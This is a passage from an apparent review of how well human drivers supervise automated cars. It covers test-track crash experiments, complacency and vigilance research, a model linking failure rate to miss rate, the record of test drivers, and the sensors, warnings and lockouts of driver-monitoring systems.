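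A preliminary group of 30 drivers received short instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road continuously for over 8 s at least once, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Only one driver steered before the car braked.

Victor and colleagues then tried to rule out inattention and ignorance. They gave 16 new drivers a two-page manual on the duty to supervise, and the car reminded them whenever they looked away for too long. Another 60 drivers received similar reminders, plus half an hour of training that usually took place days before the drive. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and watched a video on how to brake for one or steer around it. For all 76 drivers, the car neither braked for the obstacle nor warned them about it.

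With the reminders, these drivers looked at the road ahead 93% of the time between 15 and 10 s before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the preliminary group. Yet 21 of the 76 crashed (5 of the 16 with the manual and 16 of the 60 with the training).

According to Victor and colleagues, these 21 drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Distraction may still have contributed in some cases, since 38% of the trained drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last 5 s, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. But most of the drivers who crashed had looked ahead throughout those 5 s, so distraction cannot fully explain the crashes.

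In interviews, 11 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² must start when the obstacle is about 1.4 s away to stop in time. The drivers therefore had 1.6 s after the vehicle ahead swerved to start braking, or perhaps a little longer to start steering. A driver who waited to see whether the car would brake, like the driver at the stop line, could easily use up that time.

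Drivers who crashed also reported much more trust in the car, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Both groups gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. The difference still fits the interviews, in which several drivers said the car had driven so steadily until then that they expected it to deal with the obstacle too.

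The 16 drivers with the manual had already experienced a slow fault. Halfway through the drive, their car drifted into the neighbouring lane and stayed there for between 8 and 18 s unless they steered it back, which six of them did not do. The drift had shown all 16 that the car could make mistakes, but five of them still hit the rubbish bag 15 minutes later, when the car made a different one.

The crash rate probably does not apply to ordinary roads. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, a backup safety driver sat in the car, and there was no other traffic. A few said afterwards that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Some of them might well have acted sooner if the obstacle had been a real car. But the experiments show that a driver can see an obstacle, know from training that the car may not avoid it, and still leave it to the car.

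*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed in the same event when the car issued a take-over request before the obstacle came into view. These drivers had been free to look away from the road until then. The request made it clear that they had to avoid the obstacle themselves, but it also gave them more time, so the comparison with unwarned drivers cannot show how much each contributed.

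### Hands on the wheel

Many cars remind drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues required half of their 60 trained drivers to do so. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who received only reminders to watch the road. Seven of the nine were holding the wheel during the last seconds before the crash. With groups of 30, the requirement could have lowered the crash rate by up to about 16 percentage points or raised it by up to about 29, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit.

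*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) also found that drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others. About a third of drivers in each condition responded late or not at all, and crashed. This analysis comes from the same research project and appears to include the same drivers, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

The 16 drivers with the manual could choose whether to hold the wheel. All 11 who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last 5 s, and none of the five who crashed did. The 11 probably did so because they had already decided to steer, so this result doesn't show that holding the wheel prevents crashes. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel puts their hands in place without that decision, and only shortens the movement once they decide to steer.

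That shorter movement could matter more in a sudden swerve, when a driver has less than a second and can see at once that something is wrong. Pipkorn also considers it an open question whether holding the wheel helps in other kinds of conflict or when drivers are distracted.

### Faults that a driver can see coming

Sometimes the surroundings give a clue before the automation fails. A driver who sees worn lane markings might realise that the car is about to lose its lane, but a sensor that fails on a clear road gives no such sign. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared failures with and without outside clues in a driving simulator. When there was a clue, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better. Take-overs were also better with a warning 6 s before the failure, or with a continuous display of the automation's reliability, than with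 no display.

A driver who spots such a clue can prepare before the fault begins and so needs less time afterwards, but only if they connect the clue with a failure. In one of the older simulator experiments that Nilsson and colleagues cite, five of ten drivers ran into a stationary queue even though they had been told about the limits of their cruise control. They could see the queue but did not recognise that they had to take over. Some of the trained drivers on Volvo's test track responded to the rubbish bag in much the same way.

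### Needless interventions

A driver could avoid responding to a fault too late by taking over before being sure that anything is wrong, but many of these interventions would be unnecessary because the car would have handled the situation on its own.

Suppose a car fails to brake on one approach in a thousand, and otherwise starts braking at a random point between 48 m and 28 m before the stop line. A driver who waits until 28 m has 1.0 s left and is almost never wrong. A driver who takes over whenever the car has not started braking by 38 m has 1.7 s left. But on half of the normal approaches the car has not started braking by then, so this driver intervenes needlessly about 500 times for every fault caught.

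At a red light, each of these interventions does little harm, since the car was going to stop anyway. Intervening is more harmful when the car was right to keep going. Suppose a driver brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h because of a harmless shadow, and another car is following 1 s behind. If the following driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide, because the second car covers 21 m before it starts to brake and the gap was only 14 m. If the first driver brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead and the second still brakes at 7 m/s², the second car stops about 7 m behind. Drivers can brake this gently only if they intervene early rather than waiting until the last moment.

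In 2.5% of the runs in the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers took over before the steering error had begun. They left the road in a tenth as many runs. These early takeovers did no harm on an empty simulated road. Drivers who expected a fault in every run were probably quicker to take over than an ordinary driver would be.

Harsh interventions can do more damage than the fault. Nilsson and colleagues had to stop three of the 24 runs with unwanted acceleration because the driver lost control of the car by braking or steering too hard. The same happened in two of the 24 runs in which the car exceeded the speed limit. In those two, the car was still keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead and no collision was imminent, so switching off the cruise control would have been enough.

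Professional test drivers also intervene as a precaution. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews that Chu and colleagues conducted with 26 safety drivers. These drivers coped with unpredictable software by braking or steering in anticipation, taking over early, and relying on tips from one another. The interviews give the drivers' reasons but cannot show how many of the interventions were unnecessary.

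Mukherjee and colleagues also cite Jack Stilgoe's argument that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. If a test driver brakes 38 m before the line whenever the car has not yet braked, the company may never find out on which of those approaches the car would have run the light.

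## Why rarer faults are caught less often

In the example of the two cars at red lights, the driver of the more reliable car missed a larger share of its faults. Whether rarer faults mean less harm therefore depends on how quickly supervision gets worse as faults become rarer.

### Failure rate and miss rate

The amount of harm depends on two rates:

rate of uncorrected faults = failure rate × miss rate

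The failure rate is the number of faults the automation produces per mile or per hour, and the miss rate is the share of those faults that the supervisor fails to correct in time. Koopman and Osyk claim that the miss rate rises as faults become rarer. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three versions of the same car.

| Version | One fault every | Share of faults missed | One uncorrected fault every |
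|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 miles | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| Improved | 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 100,000 miles |
| Mature | 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 miles |

The improved version produces a hundredth as many faults as the early one but does ten times as much harm, because its driver is a thousand times as likely to miss a fault. To be as safe as the early version, it would need a driver who misses only one fault in 1,000. The mature version is the safest of the three, even though its driver misses half of its faults.

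To find out when an improvement helps, suppose that the miss rate grows as a power of the failure rate, with c and k constant:

miss rate = c × (failure rate)^−k

rate of uncorrected faults = c × (failure rate)^(1 − k)

The number k measures how quickly supervision gets worse as faults become rarer. Better automation lowers harm only while k is below 1. Halving the failure rate reduces harm by 29% if k is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if k is 1, and raises it by 41% if k is 1.5. In the table, k is 1.5 between the early and improved versions and about 0.57 between the improved and mature versions.

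k cannot stay above 1 forever, because nobody can miss more than all of the faults. If k remained at 1.5 beyond the improved version, the driver would miss every fault by the time the car produced one every 21,500 miles. From then on, harm would fall in proportion to the failure rate. The same limit applies to any supervisor who is mediocre to begin with. Someone who already misses one fault in ten can get at most ten times worse, so making the faults more than ten times rarer is bound to reduce harm. Rarer faults can increase harm over a wide range only if the supervisor was very good at catching the frequent ones.

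### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk divide the development of a self-driving test car into five regions:

1. The automation fails constantly, for example by heading for the edge of the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would take such a car onto public roads.
2. The automation fails fairly often but works most of the time. The supervisor expects a fault within seconds or minutes and stays alert, so the main risks are a poor correction and, eventually, fatigue.
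3. The automation fails infrequently. The supervisor loses focus and responds late or wrongly, while faults are still common enough for this to matter.
4. The automation fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly disengaged supervisor may then be good enough, if the warning comes early.
5. The automation practically never fails. The supervisor is there in case this belief turns out to be wrong, and it is hard to judge in advance how effective such a supervisor would be.

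They consider the region of infrequent failure the most dangerous and call it the "valley of degraded supervision". The curves they draw to illustrate it are hypothetical, not measured. In one scenario, supervision is comparatively poor, and the test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver for part of its development. In the other, better supervision keeps the car and driver together safe enough.

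Koopman and Osyk expect the supervisor to become less and less reliable across all five regions, even on the far side of the "valley". Harm falls at the end because few faults are left to miss and the car warns the driver of many of them. Suppose the mature car in the table warned its driver of nine in ten faults, and the driver missed one in 20 of those and half of the rest. The overall miss rate would drop from 50% to 9.5%, and an uncorrected fault would occur about once every 10.5 million miles instead of every two million.

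Koopman and Osyk warn that it is dangerous for a company to lengthen test drivers' shifts or supervise them less closely because its test car has just had a good month. They think the company probably has to do more to keep its drivers vigilant and trained as the car goes from immature to moderately mature, and they want it to review its safety case as the failure rate falls. The problem diminishes only when the car by itself is nearly as safe as a human driver.

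Frank Flemisch and colleagues gave a first sketch of a similar "unsafe valley" in 2017. Their valley lies between automation that assists a driver and automation that can drive largely on its own, so it is defined by how much the automation does rather than by how often it fails, as in Koopman and Osyk's version.

### The thousandth stop sign

Koopman's example of a car that fails to stop at the thousandth stop sign shows how large the effect on the driver has to be. He compares it with a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. The second car's driver will be ready to brake at every sign, or may switch the feature off.

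Over 1,000 signs, the unreliable car produces 500 faults and the reliable car produces one. The reliable car therefore does more harm only if its driver is more than 500 times as likely to miss a fault. If the reliable car's driver has an even chance of braking in time, the unreliable car's driver would have to miss fewer than one fault in 1,000. This seems plausible for someone who brakes at every stop sign out of habit, but Koopman gives no measurements.

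He also expects drivers to learn about each of the car's abilities separately. If the car handles red lights well but struggles where an exit ramp splits off, they may relax at red lights but keep watching at exit ramps. The failure rate therefore has to be multiplied by the miss rate for each kind of fault separately, and the results added up.

Suppose a car makes a mistake at an exit ramp once every 10 miles, and its driver misses one in 100,000 of these faults. It also runs a red light once every 1,000 miles, and the driver misses one in 100 of those. Running red lights accounts for 1% of the faults but 91% of the harm. The driver's average miss rate across all faults is only about one in 9,200, which hides the much higher rate for red lights. Fixing the exit-ramp faults completely would remove 99% of the faults but only 9% of the harm. It might even make the car more dangerous, if those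 faults had been keeping the driver alert to others.

### Experiments with imperfect monitors

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a simple computer flight simulation. The participant keeps a moving target centred with a joystick, pumps fuel between tanks, and supervises an automatic monitor that checks a set of gauges for malfunctions. The monitor sometimes misses a malfunction, which the participant then has to find.

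Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. Some used an automated monitor whose reliability stayed constant, and others used one whose reliability switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group noticed far fewer of the monitor's failures than the other group.

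An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, apparently describes the first of these experiments in more detail. Of the 16 malfunctions in every 10 minutes, the reliable monitor dealt with 14 and the unreliable one with nine, which left two or seven for the person. These failures were silent, because a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had 10 s to respond. People whose monitor varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the failures, while the detection rate stayed low for those whose monitor had constant reliability. But within the constant group, the detection rate did not differ significantly between people whose monitor failed twice in 10 minutes and those whose monitor failed seven times.

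The 1992 experiment therefore gives little evidence that rarer faults are harder to catch. It shows that people supervise worse when the failure rate never changes, perhaps because they form an opinion of the monitor early and do not revise it. With only 24 people divided among its conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the failure rate. Even its reliable monitor failed about every five minutes, far more often than a car that has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row.

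When the participants in the 1993 paper only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the monitor was. This suggests that people missed failures because the other tasks competed for their attention. Drivers who supervise an automated car officially have no other task, yet many on Volvo's test track crashed while watching the road.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested rarer failures by having people work for three sessions of about 100 minutes with automation that handled 87%, 98% or 99.7% of critical events. According to a summary by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, people supervising the more reliable automation caught a smaller share of its failures and responded to them more slowly.

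This is better evidence that the miss rate depends on the failure rate, but k was probably below 1. The most reliable automation had about 1/43 as many failures as the least reliable, so the total number of missed failures could have risen only if people had missed fewer than 2.3% of the least reliable automation's failures. That would be unusually good for this kind of task. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, people who watched the gauges without help missed 27% of the malfunctions.

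Onnasch and colleagues tested 65 engineering students with the same flight simulation, 13 in each of five groups. One group had no alarm. The other four had an alarm that never sounded falsely but failed to sound for some of the 48 malfunctions. The participants had to correct every malfunction themselves, whether or not the alarm had sounded. Assuming that they corrected every malfunction that set off the alarm, it is possible to work out what share of the silent ones they missed:

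| Reliability of the alarm | Silent malfunctions, as a share of all | Missed malfunctions, as a share of all | Implied miss rate for silent malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 31.25% | 9.3% | 30% |
| 75% | 25% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 54% |
| 93.75% | 6.25% | 4.2% | 67% |

Silent malfunctions were five times rarer with the most reliable alarm than with the least reliable one, and people missed 67% of them, up from 30%, which gives a k of about 0.5. If people also missed 1% of the malfunctions that set off the alarm, k would be about 0.4. Both values are imprecise because the differences in overall detection between the four alarm groups were not statistically significant, and each person with the most reliable alarm encountered only three silent malfunctions in half an hour.

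The experiment also recorded that people with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges throughout, while those with the least reliable alarm looked at them more and more. These changes occurred when there was no alarm and people had to decide whether that meant all was well. People with the most reliable alarm rated it 87% reliable on average, when the true figure was about 94%. They knew that it missed some malfunctions, so overestimating its reliability does not explain why they checked the gauges too little.

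Onnasch and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that people and automation together detected more as the automation became more reliable. This again suggests a k below 1. However, automation that was less than about 70% reliable was worse than none.

### Rare targets

People also overlook rare things when no automation is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures, much as an airport screener looks for knives in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

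When the tools became 50 times rarer, the volunteers' miss rate rose about fourfold, so k was about 0.4. The number of missed tools per 100 pictures still fell, from 3.5 to 0.3, because the drop in the number of tools outweighed the rise in the miss rate.

None of these experiments produced a k above 1, but they were unlikely to, because people missed many of the frequent faults or targets too. If someone misses 30% of frequent faults, their miss rate can rise only about threefold as faults become rarer. An attentive driver whose car always ignores red lights might miss only one in many thousands, so their miss rate could rise far more.

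Two driving experiments from earlier sections allow a very rough comparison. In the simulator study by Mole and colleagues, drivers met a steering fault in every 15-second run and left the road in about 0.25% of the runs. On Volvo's test track, the obstacle appeared after half an hour of automated driving, and of the drivers who had to avoid it themselves, 28% crashed. If these are treated as faults every 15 seconds and every 30 minutes, the faults became 120 times rarer and the miss rate rose about 110-fold, which makes k roughly 1. However, the faults were of different kinds and left different amounts of time to respond, and one experiment used a simulator and the other a real car. The comparison is too rough to show whether k is above or below 1, but it suggests that drivers' miss rates can rise by a much larger factor than those of people watching gauges.

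### Checking less can be reasonable

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to using the word "complacency" for what these experiments measure. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and it can be optimal to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will then miss some failures. To show that operators are complacent, researchers have to compare how often operators check the system with how often they should, not just count missed failures.

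A simple model shows what a supervisor of this kind would do. Suppose that a driver checks the car r times a minute, that each check costs effort c, that an uncorrected fault costs L, and that checking twice as often halves the miss rate, so that the miss rate is a/r. With faults occurring at rate f, the total cost per minute is:

cost = f × L × a/r + c × r

The cost is lowest when r = √(fLa/c). If faults become four times rarer, the driver should check half as often. The miss rate then doubles, and harm falls by half. This corresponds to a k of 0.5, which matches the estimate from the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, but that estimate is too rough for the match to mean much.

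The result depends on how much each check helps. Suppose instead that every additional check per minute halves the miss rate. If faults become half as common, the driver's best response is to drop one check per minute, which doubles the miss rate and leaves harm unchanged, so k is 1. If the miss rate responds more steeply to checking, k can exceed 1. The driver would still be better off with the improved car, because the effort saved outweighs the extra risk, but a pedestrian would bear some of that risk without saving any effort.

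*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes the comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for, using a flight simulation in which one task was automated. In its model, the best pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

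Moray and Inagaki's objection affects whether anyone should blame the supervisor, but not how likely the supervisor is to catch the fault. A driver who checks less for good reasons brakes just as late as one who checks less out of laziness. The objection also matters when choosing a remedy, because reminding people that the system is imperfect is unlikely to achieve much if they already know this and have decided that checking is not worth the effort.

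### Experienced operators

In a related pattern, the more of a task automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies in which more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer performance after a failure. The core of the dispute over the effect is whether students with a computer game can tell us much about professionals.

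This is indirect evidence for Koopman and Osyk's claim, because the 18 studies compared systems by how much of a task they took over, not by how often they failed. A car that both steers and brakes does more than a car that only brakes, but either could fail once a day or once a year.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a failure, and by one measure it improved their awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they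 also question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computer support kept working, so it would not be surprising if good support helped the operators. Testing the lumberjack effect would have required the support system itself to stop working or give wrong advice. They also point out that the experiment had only eight crews per condition, that the awareness measure covered which readings were important but not their current values, and that the operators reported feeling less involved with more automation.

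The reply is persuasive for supervisability, because supervising automation means catching the automation's own faults. But it only removes one piece of evidence against the effect. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they consider it an open question whether the effect occurs there.

### The record of test drivers

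Trained test drivers are an obvious source of evidence because they supervise automation for a living. In 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, defended road testing in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*. He argues that a company can measure how often its car needs help and how often its drivers fail to provide it. If the resulting risk is no higher than an ordinary driver's, he says, testing endangers the public no more than pizza delivery does.

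Templeton mentions reports that Uber's cars needed help every 13 miles and that Google's, now Waymo's, needed it every 80,000 miles. He estimates that ordinary drivers have about one injury crash every 2 million miles. If every missed fault led to an injury, Uber's drivers could miss at most one fault in about 150,000 to match that rate, while Waymo's could miss one in 25. These limits are stricter than necessary, since many missed faults would injure nobody. The comparison also illustrates the condition on k. The acceptable miss rate rises in proportion as faults become rarer, so testing becomes safer as the car improves, unless the drivers' miss rate rises faster.

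Many companies put two people in a test car, one to watch the road and another to monitor the software and look up fairly often. Templeton expects a pair to miss less than one person would, partly because the work is less boring with someone else there and partly because one can briefly rest while the other watches. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two lapse at the same moments. If each misses one fault in 100 and their lapses are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. If the second person misses half the faults the first one misses, because both relax on the same quiet road, the pair misses one in 200.

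Templeton also thinks difficult traffic might help drivers catch faults, since a complicated junction that confuses the car may also make the test driver more alert. Some faults would then come when the driver is best prepared for them, so a company that measured its drivers' alertness at random moments would overestimate how many faults they miss. It would underestimate the number if the worst faults came on empty roads, where drivers don't expect them.

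One defender of road testing for self-driving cars accepts that better automation can make supervision harder. Ordinary cruise control is safe, he argues, because drivers have to adjust it every few miles and so stay alert, and an excellent system is safe because it hardly ever needs them. In between there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make even professional drivers complacent but not good enough to do without them. He disagrees with critics of road testing about whether companies can get through this stage at an acceptable risk by using pairs of drivers, monitoring and better simulation. He gives no crash figures for test programmes, so he shows how the risk could be acceptable but not that it was.

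### Measuring the curve on the road

Nobody seems to have measured on public roads how the miss rate changes with the failure rate, partly because it would take so much driving. Researchers would have to record 10 million miles with the early car from the first table to see ten missed faults. With the mature car they would need 20 million miles, which would produce only 20 faults, ten of them missed. The company would probably have changed the software, and with it the failure rate, long before then.

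Companies do count how often drivers intervene, but this number combines several things:

interventions per mile = failure rate × (1 − miss rate) + needless interventions per mile

Interventions can therefore become rarer because the car produces fewer faults, because the driver misses more of them, or because the driver no longer makes precautionary interventions. The last of these can have a very large effect. In the earlier example of the car that fails to brake for one red light in a thousand, a driver who takes control 38 m before the stop line intervenes about 500 times for every fault. If the driver comes to trust the car and waits until 28 m, interventions fall by a factor of about 500 even though the software has not changed. Under the earlier illustrative response times, the chance of braking in time for a real fault falls from 62% to 15%.

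## How attention changes over minutes and months, and what driver monitoring does

A driver who brakes late for a red light may have come to trust the car over several months, or may have been watching for too long that day. Many cars now monitor the driver and respond to signs of inattention, such as a long look at a phone, but none can directly measure how ready the driver is to deal with a fault.

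### The first half hour

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published research on a wartime problem. Radar operators had to watch a screen for the occasional blip of an enemy target, and in a task that imitated theirs, people detected fewer signals the longer they watched, even though they were motivated to do well. Thousands of reports on vigilance have followed, as Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) note in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*

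Broadbent and Gregory suggested in 1965 that the decline occurs because people become less willing to respond to doubtful signals, while Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that the load on attention and memory is responsible. Suppose a supervisor at first catches 89% of faults and wrongly suspects a fault in 11% of harmless situations. In the standard mathematical model of detection, if the supervisor becomes reluctant to act and so catches only 69% of faults, false suspicions also drop, to about 2%. If the supervisor catches only 69% because faults have become harder to tell from normal driving, false suspicions stay at 11%.

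A company could therefore track its test drivers' needless interventions over a shift. If these disappear, drivers may have become reluctant to act, and rewarding early interventions might help. If they continue while drivers miss more faults, a break is probably better.

A driver has more to look at than a radar operator, but long monitoring is risky in driving too, according to *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), which cites a 2018 simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues. The paper's own experiment suggests that supervision can be poor from the start. In it, 91 students used a desktop simulator, and all of them also had to remember numbers shown on a separate laptop. Each drive lasted less than three minutes and included two obstacles that the automation did not detect, a fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle.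 Students who supervised the automation looked away more and failed to respond to the obstacles more often than those who drove by hand. Fatigue can hardly explain this after two minutes, so the automation probably led them to give more attention to the laptop.

In the study *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, seven people acted as safety drivers for 25 laps of a route on real roads in Sydney. Their attention fell as they became used to the technology. Because they gained experience with each lap, the study cannot separate the effect of supervising for a long time from that of growing trust. The same problem arises in any drive without faults, since a driver who has supervised for half an hour has also seen the car work for half an hour.

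### A month with partial automation

Field studies can show slower changes, because participants drive an instrumented car for weeks as if it were their own. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system from Volvo that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 drivers in three groups, whose cars had different versions of the software. Analysts used video to record how often drivers did something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. The table gives the share of motorway driving time spent on such activities.

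| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time throughout. A typical trip included only 13 minutes of motorway driving, so the half-hour decline in vigilance is unlikely to explain these differences.

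The increase in groups A and B is based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction among ten people, so the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist could have risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 16. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. But averaged over the whole month by hours driven, groups A and B were slightly less distracted with it (about 11% of the time, compared with 14% for group A and 12% for group B when driving by hand).

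Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first. The automation did not create that driver's wish to eat, though it may have made eating seem safe. Researchers also trained the groups differently, telling groups A and B mainly about the system's limits but telling group C about its benefits and demonstrating it to them. Group C also drove more on motorways, so the study cannot show whether the training made them less attentive.

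Drivers may change what they do with their hands sooner than where they look. Drivers in Group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. Drivers in Group B almost never took both hands off the wheel in either period, but they also became more distracted.

Another MIT study covered 290 occasions on which drivers chose to switch off Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, according to the researchers quoted in Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds*. Part of the difference may arise because people who have just taken the wheel have good reason to look ahead. By contrast, Loveday (2021) reported an IIHS study suggesting that Level 2 systems may increase awareness.

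Tesla's application to offer Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Europe provides figures on a much larger scale. Tesla's *Article 39* covers 513 million lane changes in North America and reports that the monitoring system had warned the driver in the 7 s before only 2.5% of them. Tesla regards this as evidence of high attentiveness, but the system gives no warning when it fails to detect inattention, and drivers who know when a warning is due can avoid it. Tesla also reports 67% fewer signs of fatigue on highways than among people driving Teslas by hand, but acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for the time of day. These are fleet averages, so they don't show how an individual's attention changes over a year of use.

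### What the sensors detect

A driver monitoring system infers attention from behaviour. Many Level 2 cars measure the small turning force, or torque, a hand applies to the steering wheel. Others detect touch or point a camera at the driver's face.

| Signal | What it registers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A force that turns the wheel | A hand resting still; the difference between a hand and a knee |
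| Touch sensor in the wheel | Contact with the rim | Where the driver is looking |
| Head direction | Which way the face points | Eye movements without a turn of the head |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | Whether the driver has understood the scene |
| Blinking and eyelid closure | Signs of drowsiness | A driver who is awake but distracted |

The system in the Sydney study compared the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. It counted an object fully if it was close to the direction the driver was facing, and half if it was slightly further to the side. This is more informative than checking whether the driver faces forward, because an attentive driver has to look around at a junction. But the system used only the sideways angle of the head and did not track the eyes, so a driver looking down at a phone in their lap could appear to be watching the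 car ahead.

Even perfect eye tracking would often miss the most important thing, whether the driver intends to intervene. Most of the drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track had been looking ahead, so a gaze camera would have classed them as attentive. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for Level 2 cars, treats the driver's intention to intervene separately from availability and engagement in driving. But a driver who intends to brake and one who expects the car to brake may look exactly alike until one of them moves. The specification provides a common vocabulary and considerations for design and validation, but ISO states that it contains no specific technical requirements.

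### Warnings, lockouts and stopping the car

When the sensors detect too little engagement, most systems start with a mild warning, because a sudden loud one might annoy the driver or startle them into swerving. If the driver does not respond, the warning gets stronger, often adding sound or vibration to the lights. Some cars eventually slow down or stop. They usually keep steering as they slow, because it would be dangerous to stop steering if the driver were asleep. Some then prevent the driver from turning the automation back on for a while, which engineers call a lockout.

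Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Autopilot monitored drivers through steering torque at the time, although the car had a camera facing the driver. Its first reminder was silent, a flashing light and a message on the central screen, and could last about 15 s before a tone sounded. In the final stage, Autopilot sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

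The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that ended at the silent stage became 26% more frequent per mile and those that escalated became 64% less frequent, as drivers learned to respond before the tone.

The drivers may not have become more attentive. In the periods around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and drivers also looked away from the road and did other things more. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had discovered "windows of opportunity" in which they could do something else without a serious penalty. They analysed only the time from 10 s before each reminder to 10 s after it, so the study does not measure how attentive drivers were the rest of the time.

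The torque sensor did not reliably detect whether drivers were holding the wheel. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but presumably was not moving it enough for the sensor to register. These drivers were warned even though they were doing what the car required, and they learned that nudging the wheel would stop the warning. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if a system trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that.

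Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may largely reflect a change in that driver's behavior. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of a lockout, which suggests they had not noticed the message or did not accept it.

### Long glances and short ones

A warning that comes after several seconds is rarely early enough to help a driver correct a fault that has already begun. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 m in 15 s, and the silent failures in bends described earlier left the driver only two or three seconds to respond. Monitoring is useful mainly because it can shorten glances away from the road before any fault occurs.

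Suppose a fault leaves 3 s, and a driver needs 1.5 s to correct it once they look up. They can then afford to keep looking away for another 1.5 s after the fault begins. If glances last g seconds, with g greater than 1.5, and a fault is equally likely at any moment, then:

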